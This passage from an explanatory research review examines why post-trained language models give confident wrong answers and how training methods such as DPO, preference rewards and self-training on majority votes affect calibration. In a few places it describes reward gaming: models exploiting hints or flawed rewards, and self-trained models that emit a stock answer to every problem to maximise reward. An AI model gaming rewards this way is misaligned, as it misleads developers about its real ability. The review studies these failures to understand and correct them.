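The base models were less than 95% confident in at least 99% of their errors. Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35, though most errors were still made with less than 95% confidence. It also produced many more confident right answers, so more confident errors alone do not prove overconfidence. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, are better evidence. When the base models were at least 95% confident, they were right about as often as their confidence implied, but the post-trained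 models were not.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. A separate breakdown by question collection implies a smaller drop in accuracy among answers given with at least 95% confidence, from about 99% to between 85% and 94%. The tables also conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered overall accuracy. But in both, confident errors increased greatly and confident answers became less reliable.

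Part of the increase comes from the chat format, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models a plain question without these markers. By their counts, this removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. These figures don't support the paper's general claim that most of the increase comes from changes to the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Without the markers, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models were worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat format.

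A better test of the cause follows a single model through its training. The developers of Tülu 3, an open assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, published a copy of the model after each stage:

| Stage | What the stage trains on | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Text | 63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 258 |
| Preference training | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 621 |
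| Reinforcement learning | Automatic right-or-wrong grades | 852 |

Confident errors increased at every stage of training. Training on example answers added 195 and preference training added 363, before right-or-wrong grading, the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize, added another 231. The stages always ran in the same order, so the comparison can't show what each would do alone, but it suggests that right-or-wrong grading is only one of several causes.

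Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the effect of preference training. The method used here, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes the loss

L = −ln σ(β × Δ)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since this training began. The slope of the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, even if the model has no knowledge that supports the preferred answer. The push does fade, however, and when β × Δ reaches 5 it is below 1% of its maximum.

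Capping the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain, had little effect in normal use. It reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by 2.4% after one pass through the training data. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the cap, or 35% fewer. But it already made 1,615 before this training, so the cap mainly prevented an increase.

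### Why repeated sampling misses these errors

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to a question disagree. It uses the same grouping by meaning as the agreement measure of Nakkiran and colleagues:

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is unsure.

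Resampling can reveal errors only if errors vary more than right answers do. Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors from the post-trained Mistral-7B ten times each at a moderate level of randomness, and 68.4% of them recurred, compared with 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. The right answer appeared in about 7% of samples or fewer. As an error detector, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, barely better than chance.

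Sampling could still catch the many errors made with lower confidence. In a related test that included only answers with at least 95% confidence, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54. Such answers rarely vary, so checking for variation does little to identify the wrong ones.

On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get 10 to 10,000 views a month, and less common for the most popular ones. This pattern fits a combination of the two accounts, in which a base model guesses about a little-known subject and post-training makes the guess confident. It is weaker evidence about errors on facts the model knows well.

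### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct, the assistant will learn to express confidence.

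Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by attaching different confidence scores to two copies of the same answer. One copy ended with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for answers that people had rejected. When the researchers gave the better of two answers a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

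The study also found that models reported high confidence more uniformly after preference training. But the test of reward models used numerical confidence scores, so it does not show that reward models, or the people who ranked the answers, favour a confident tone. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data rarely contain such scores, so the preference for high ones could be an artefact of unfamiliar input.

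They propose two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer a high score on answers that people chose and a low score on answers that people rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1 and the model states 90% confidence. An answer with an r̂ of 1.5 then gets a final reward of 1.9, but one with an r̂ of 0.5 gets only 0.1.

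In tests on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, both corrections improved calibration over standard training, with similar or higher accuracy. With the retrained reward model, Llama3-8B's calibration error on school mathematics problems fell by 6.4 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Neither correction needs an answer key, which makes them easy to apply but also means they tie confidence to what people prefer. If people prefer a popular falsehood, the corrected reward will still be higher for stating it confidently.

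### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Where the right answers are available, a developer can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q after each answer. They added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for being right:

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 97% confidence earns −0.94, but at 10% confidence it earns −0.01. A right answer at 97% earns almost 1.

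If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would face different levels of uncertainty. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

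| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model was right 63% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37. These figures are consistent with a model that states nearly 100% confidence in every answer, which this reward does not penalize. But the base model already overstated its confidence, so the reward did not create the overconfidence. Training with this reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose, and increased it on the other datasets.

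The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA. In a separate run on mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty reached 0.09 even without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

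Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed about the same, so the new reward mainly changed the model's stated confidence. The method also needs reliable answer keys, and Damani and colleagues tested it on only one small model. Outside its training tasks, that model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

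## The view that a model treats its own words as evidence

Rewards for certainty act during training, but another possible cause acts while the model is writing. In training, a model learns from text that people wrote, so each sentence may carry new information about the world. When it answers a question, it predicts each token from the preceding text in the same way, but part of that text is now its own. If it relies on its own guess as it would on a source, it becomes more certain without gaining any new information.

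### How a guess becomes evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records omit what the expert knew. It correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize:

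P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1

The model then has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random and has a 1 in 2 chance of finding it. But it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picks, because every choice in its training data came from someone who knew. The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, written "do", which is no evidence of where the prize was:

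P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. A model is asked about a research paper, is unsure who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". The text now contains the statement that Maxwell wrote the paper, and the model may build on it as if it were true.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the model gives Maxwell a 40% chance of being the author. If Maxwell wrote the paper, there is a 90% chance that the work was done in Cambridge, and otherwise a 10% chance. Suppose also that when the model's training text names an author, the name is right 95% of the time. The probability of Cambridge then depends on how the model treats the name it has just written:

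- As its own guess: 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.42
- As a source: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

A guess that is probably wrong has doubled the probability of the next claim. Post-training may strengthen the effect by teaching a model to write like an expert. Experts' statements are more reliable than most, and experts seldom correct themselves partway through their published writing.

Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model trained on more of the same text would still have this problem, because its predictions of that text are already correct. They propose training the model further on its own outputs, with feedback on the results. They prove that this works in an idealized setting and demonstrate it with small models that play simple games. Without feedback, training a model on its own answers can entrench mistakes.

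A model can't just ignore its own words, because later steps in a calculation may need a written result that the model could not have produced in one go. So if this view is right, writing something down should do harm when it is a guess and help when the model has worked it out.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early ChatGPT models, 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

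In new conversations, GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of the false claims it had made in its justifications, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So missing knowledge can't explain most of these claims. The percentages may be somewhat inflated, because every claim was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also score well.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can't reliably answer in a single step. When they told the models to think step by step, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions and to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Many newer models reason before they answer, which keeps them from committing to an answer too early in this way. But a mistake within the reasoning can still lead to more mistakes, as it did in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures.

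Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that errors snowball faster in larger models. The study had open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters write long factual answers, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. It then compared the rate of unsupported claims at the start and end of the answers. These are the results for the Qwen3 models on one set of questions, LongFact++:

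| Parameters | Unsupported claims, whole answer | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Approximate rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 63% | 14% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 38% | 49% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 41% | 27% | 87% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 35% | 21% | 97% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 31% | 19% | 82% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 25% | 11% | 153% | 17 |

Larger models made fewer errors overall. The rise in percentage points (the last column, calculated from the two before it) grew from 9 in the smallest model to 23 at 4 billion parameters, but was 15 to 20 in the larger models. The relative rises at 8 and 32 billion parameters exceed the one at 4 billion only because those models started with fewer errors. The paper's headline figure, a 39-fold increase in this relative rise, comes from a set of biographies on which the 1.7-billion-parameter model started with 90%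 of its claims unsupported, so its error rate could rise by at most about 11% of its starting value.

A second measure supports the claim better. Chakrabarti compared how often a claim was unsupported when it followed another unsupported claim and when it followed a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, about 80% of claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim and 74% after a supported one. In the larger model, the rates were about 50% and 29%, so the absolute gap grew too.

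Errors may also cluster because some parts of a subject are obscure. The analysis included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, which helps control for hard topics but not for hard passages within a topic. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the models were writing. Where a model's predictions diverged from a stronger model's, the intervention lowered the probability of tokens on which the two disagreed by an unusual amount. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. The intervention prevented 21% to 60% of second errors when applied only between one false claim and the next claim.

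The intervention shows that choices made after an error affect what follows. But it depends on the stronger model's probabilities, which bring in outside information, and Chakrabarti presents it as an upper limit rather than a usable method. The automatic fact-checking still needs a human spot check.

Repeated sampling was less useful for detecting errors after the first one. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, disagreement among samples (semantic entropy) was 28% to 34% lower on later false claims than on the first. This fits the argument that a model becomes less uncertain once a guess is part of the text.

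### More confidence in its own answers

The same effect could extend to a later turn of the conversation, when a user asks the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on six pairs of base and post-trained models. They first measured calibration from the answer probabilities on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. These are the ECE values:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
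|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training added 13.1 percentage points to ECE on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. The format matters more when a model has to judge an answer. The researchers placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's turn, then asked the post-trained model how likely it was to be right. They measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", by a stated percentage and by a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own:

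| Questions | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The first four rows are averages over the six open-weight models. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same pattern. If the pattern came mainly from a tendency to please the user, the models would have rated the user's answers more highly.

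A model has some reason to be more confident in its own answer, since an answer it chose is more likely to be right than an arbitrary option. But in the multiple-choice test, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, and three of them were wrong. An option's placement there carried no information about whether it was right, yet it still raised the model's confidence. Part of the gap may come from a small difference in wording, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

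To reduce this overconfidence, the researchers present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. On MMLU, this reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the measure, and required no retraining. But the models remained overconfident. Their ratings of the four options still added up to 135% to 243% on average, instead of 100%. Relabelling also leaves the answer unchanged.

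### Answers fixed before the reasoning

If a model treats its own words as evidence, its confidence should grow as it writes. But sometimes a model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off a model's written reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they made the model answer immediately, several times, and recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning. They called confidence premature if this agreement did not rise steadily (a rank correlation below 0.4 between agreement and cutoff point).

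They tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters and used another model, o3-mini, to look for flaws in the reasoning. On commonsense questions, prematurely confident reasoning had 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 where confidence grew gradually. The link was much weaker elsewhere: 5.84 against 4.36 on legal reasoning, 2.78 against 2.50 on graduate-level science and 1.14 against 1.05 on multi-step stories. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. In one case, a model answered A, its choice from the start, although its reasoning favoured D.

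Such cases don't fit the view that a model talks itself into an answer, because the reasoning came after the decision and had little influence on it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mixture of the two patterns in a 4-billion-parameter model answering short yes-or-no arithmetic questions. The model's preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before it stated the answer. This happened after about 25 or more tokens of writing when the question was whether a sum was even, but after only about 5 when it was which of two sums was larger. The preference matched the answer the model went on to give, including when that answer was wrong.

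Early confidence can also be a sign that a model is taking a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models hints or flawed rewards that let them reach an accepted answer without solving the problem. A measure of how early the model's predictions settled detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.90, depending on the task. The models' stated confidence was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.33 to 0.76.

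Gai and colleagues also trained models to build confidence gradually. They used reinforcement learning, which scores each answer relative to others for the same question, and changed the score A to:

A′ = A − η × Σₖ wₖcₖ

Here cₖ is the share of correct answers when the reasoning is cut off at point k, and η sets the strength of the change. The weights wₖ at the six points from 0% to 100% are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. If the share of correct answers rises evenly from 0 to 1, the sum is −0.7 and the score goes up. If the model is right at every point, the sum is zero and the model gets no bonus for the reasoning.

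On a hard arithmetic puzzle, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1% and cut the share of answers with flawed reasoning from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the gain came from giving credit to wrong answers whose reasoning had reached the right answer along the way. When the researchers applied the change only to correct answers, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. Gains on science questions were 3 to 6 points. On a mathematics competition, the number of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 11 to 13 out of 30.

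The method targets confident errors only indirectly. Because c counts correct answers, a model that is certain of the same wrong answer at every point has a sum of zero, as does a model that is right throughout. The wrong model loses the ordinary reward for being right but receives no extra penalty for its early certainty. The method also needs an answer key, and the researchers measured accuracy and reasoning flaws rather than calibration.

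In a comparison of base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions, premature confidence was more common in the larger models. A larger model may be able to answer more of the questions correctly straight away, so this is not necessarily a fault.

### Whether longer reasoning helps calibration

If each sentence a model writes adds false support for its first guess, longer reasoning should make it more overconfident. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) formalize this idea in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*. In their account, the first few tokens fix a hypothesis, later tokens tend to agree with it, and confidence rises while accuracy stays the same. Their test, on 47 trick questions with an 8-billion-parameter model, gives little support. Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.104 with light reasoning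 to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every level. These results are incompatible because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) provides stronger evidence of harm from reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, estimated how confident experts were in statements about climate science and about causes of cancer. On the climate statements, its estimates were 6 points too high on average without reasoning and 21.3 points too high with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer statements, the excess grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points with up to 320 tokens.

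Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary models built on the same four base systems, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA's factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129 for an ordinary Qwen model and 0.042 for a reasoning version. Their accuracy was almost the same (71.8% and 72.7%), so the improvement did not come from knowing more answers.

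Reasoning also reduced overconfidence when the task was to find every solution to a problem. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to list all valid timetables, or all subsets of a list of numbers with a given sum, and then to state how confident they were. With brief reasoning, the gap between this confidence and the share of solutions found was above 78 points for every model family. The gap was at least 18 points smaller in models trained for long reasoning, but it was still above 56 points in the open-weight ones.

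Extra reasoning had no consistent effect in more recent commercial models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort produced wider ranges but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. Some models declined more questions at low effort, which makes the effort levels hard to compare.

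The results of these experiments conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. The Gemini test compared a model's estimates with the confidence of experts, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its own answer with its accuracy. The Gemini test also varied the amount of reasoning within one model, while Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models with different training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning often disrupted calibration in mathematics, but they measured agreement among repeated answers rather than stated confidence.

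The content of the reasoning also seems to matter more than its length. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a model kept the same answer, Cleisthenes, throughout its reasoning, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered when it found a reason to reject him. Calibration became significantly worse when the researchers removed such detours from the reasoning, and ordinary models improved when examples showed them how to explore alternatives. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. When Guan and colleagues added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer from a model that reasoned briefly, the model produced more correct solutions, but its overconfidence fell only slightly.

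## The view that training on its own answers fixes a model's mistakes in place

Training a model on its own answers can entrench its mistakes for every later user, but it lets developers get the reward from the model itself at almost no cost. Reinforcement learning normally needs an answer key or a program that marks each attempt. These are expensive to produce for hard problems and may not exist for problems that people cannot solve.

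### Rewards from votes and certainty

With a majority-vote reward, a model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt that reaches the most common final answer earns 1 point and the rest earn 0, and training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the model answers 12 in five of eight attempts and 15 in the other three, the five attempts each earn a point even if the right answer is 15.

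A certainty reward scores each attempt by the model's own probabilities. One version uses the average log-probability of the tokens in the attempt. Another, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards do the same thing, which is to sharpen the preferences a model already has. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their derivation starts from a common training objective:

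average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. The probabilities that maximize this objective have a known form, in which each answer y with reward r(y) gets

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The majority answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has 0. If the majority answer starts with probability p, its new probability p′ is therefore

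p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

or, written as odds,

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each idealized round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is right. With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% of the time, and various others the rest of the time:

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
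|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Four rounds turn a lead of five percentage points into near-certainty, although the model has learned nothing new about the problem. If the right answer had started at 40%, the same four rounds would have raised it to 97%.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer stays the same throughout training and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. If every update reaches the optimum, the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. The researchers checked these assumptions on four mathematics problems, using 1,024 samples for each vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples, remained the most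 common throughout, and had more than 98% after 50 steps.

Votes in ordinary training use far fewer samples, so the majority answer may change. With eight samples, the number He and colleagues usually used, the right answer in the example above would outnumber the wrong one in about 36% of first-round votes. Luck in the early votes can therefore decide which answer takes over.

The derivation also measures each round's penalty from the previous round's model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, training with β = 1 would stop at 64%. But developers use much smaller values of β, which barely restrain the model. He and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the decline in accuracy by only about 40 steps.

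Other work reaches similar conclusions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier proposition that majority-vote rewards drive the probability of a model's most likely answer to 1. In a simplified model, *Co-RL* (2026) proves that training on majority votes raises accuracy on a problem if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. The paper proposes that models take their labels from each other instead of from their own votes.

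### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. At first, training on the majority vote among the model's own answers matched or beat training on the true answers on three sets of problems. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

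The five rewards they compared failed in different ways. Accuracy declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Some of the decline therefore came from loopholes in the rewards and had little to do with mistaken beliefs about the problems.

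The early gains can also be misleading. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with certainty rewards and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. They counted right answers in the required format and right answers in any format:

| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

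The early improvement came from better formatting, and the model then became worse at mathematics. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.) Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence, because words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer in the reasoning. However, they did not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

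In the most extreme cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own majority votes. On one collection of problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. It ended up writing nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. This gets the highest possible reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority vote. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, but choosing when to stop requires information from outside the model, in the form of a small set of problems with known answers.

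The pattern extends beyond mathematics. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four certainty rewards on programming tasks and found that they improved performance early on but later risked reinforcing wrong solutions. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026), models earned rewards from their own evaluations of their actions. They rated up to 60% of their actions positively, but completed fewer tasks than models that also earned rewards for matching their evaluations to real outcomes.

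It is less clear that He and colleagues are right to call collapse inevitable. Accuracy stayed about level in some of their own experiments with self-certainty. In a small Qwen model that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, more than 80% of the vote-based rewards also stayed correct throughout training.

The starting model seems to matter a great deal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting helped only models that had already specialized in mathematics, and that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model improved with majority voting after they trained it on worked reasoning, though not after they trained it only on final solutions.

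### Mistakes on individual problems

A model can keep its overall accuracy while becoming certain of the mistakes it already makes, which is harder to notice than a model giving the same number as its answer to every question. To look for this, He and colleagues took 25 problems from MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems similar in subject and form to the text that models learn from. They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem for 100 passes, rewarding each attempt by its average log-probability, with no voting.

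On 22 of the 25 problems, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong. On the two problems that improved, the model was wrong at first when it took the most likely token at each step, but the most confident of its sampled attempts was usually right. Training favoured its most confident attempts until its usual answer changed, so the reward gave the model no new information.

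The size of the training set affects whether the whole model collapses. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, and accuracy collapsed with 512 or more. They conclude that self-generated rewards are safe for small, specialized sets, such as the questions a user wants answered.

However, "safe" here means only that the model keeps its general ability. With 32 problems per step, the model went through a set of 32 problems 600 times and came to agree with itself almost completely on all of them. In a harsher test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, and agreement among the samples was still rising towards 100%. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on other competition problems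 improved.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for why larger sets cause collapse. Some of a model's parameters affect its answer to one problem, but others push its answers to all problems the same way, for example towards a favourite number. With N problems, a parameter that affects only one of them receives 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. Adding problems slows the sharpening of each individual answer and gives the shared push more time to take over. The critical number of problems is approximately

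N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where λ is the strength of the shared push, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts it, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In one set of simulations, with 62% initial confidence and a weak shared push, collapse became likely at about 536 problems.

In Ding's model with two possible answers and three samples per vote, the shared push grows only while the probability of an answer is between 21% and 79%. Problems on which the AI is more certain resist the collapse, but the AI also keeps its initial answers to them, right or wrong. A confident error would therefore survive even in a training run that looked stable.

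Ding tested the mechanism in a small neural network that compared sums of digits. Removing the shared push prevented collapse in every run, and putting it back caused collapse again. The best method for predicting which networks would collapse was right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. Nobody has yet tested this account in a full-size language model.

### How wrong votes can improve a model

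Training a model on its own answers can change some of its majority answers from wrong to right. In a study by He and colleagues, two mathematics models trained on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition without the answers. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model was right on 50.8% of the problems when it took a majority vote of 1,024 samples. After training, it was right 68.1% of the time with a single attempt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on its old majority vote by 11.6 points. If training had only strengthened the majority answer to each problem, neither model could have beaten its old majority vote.

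One explanation is that training on one problem changes a model's answers to others. He and colleagues took six problems on which a model's most confident attempt was usually wrong, and trained the model on them one at a time. Each time, the model began to answer two unseen problems correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two problems had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment. The model's confident attempts at them already tended to be right, so any training that sharpened its answers in general could have helped.

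*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Training normally averages or adds up the changes computed from dozens or hundreds of problems and applies them all at once. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and does lasting harm only if it changes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

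Suppose a batch contains B problems. Let G be the total update from the true answers and E the extra update caused by wrong votes. The updates from true answers have something in common, so in a large batch the length of G grows roughly in proportion to B. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the length of E grows only as √B:

|E| / |G| ∝ √B / B = 1/√B

Quadrupling the batch then halves the relative error, no matter how many of the votes are wrong. If the errors share a direction, E also grows in proportion to B, so a larger batch does not help.

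Wilson and colleagues measured these updates on five open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for noise, the updates from majority votes and from true answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, for every model. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those problems.

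They then corrupted the true rewards on purpose. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they flipped about the same number by a rule, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update matched the true one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and negative values mean a push the wrong way. (Sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1.)

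| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
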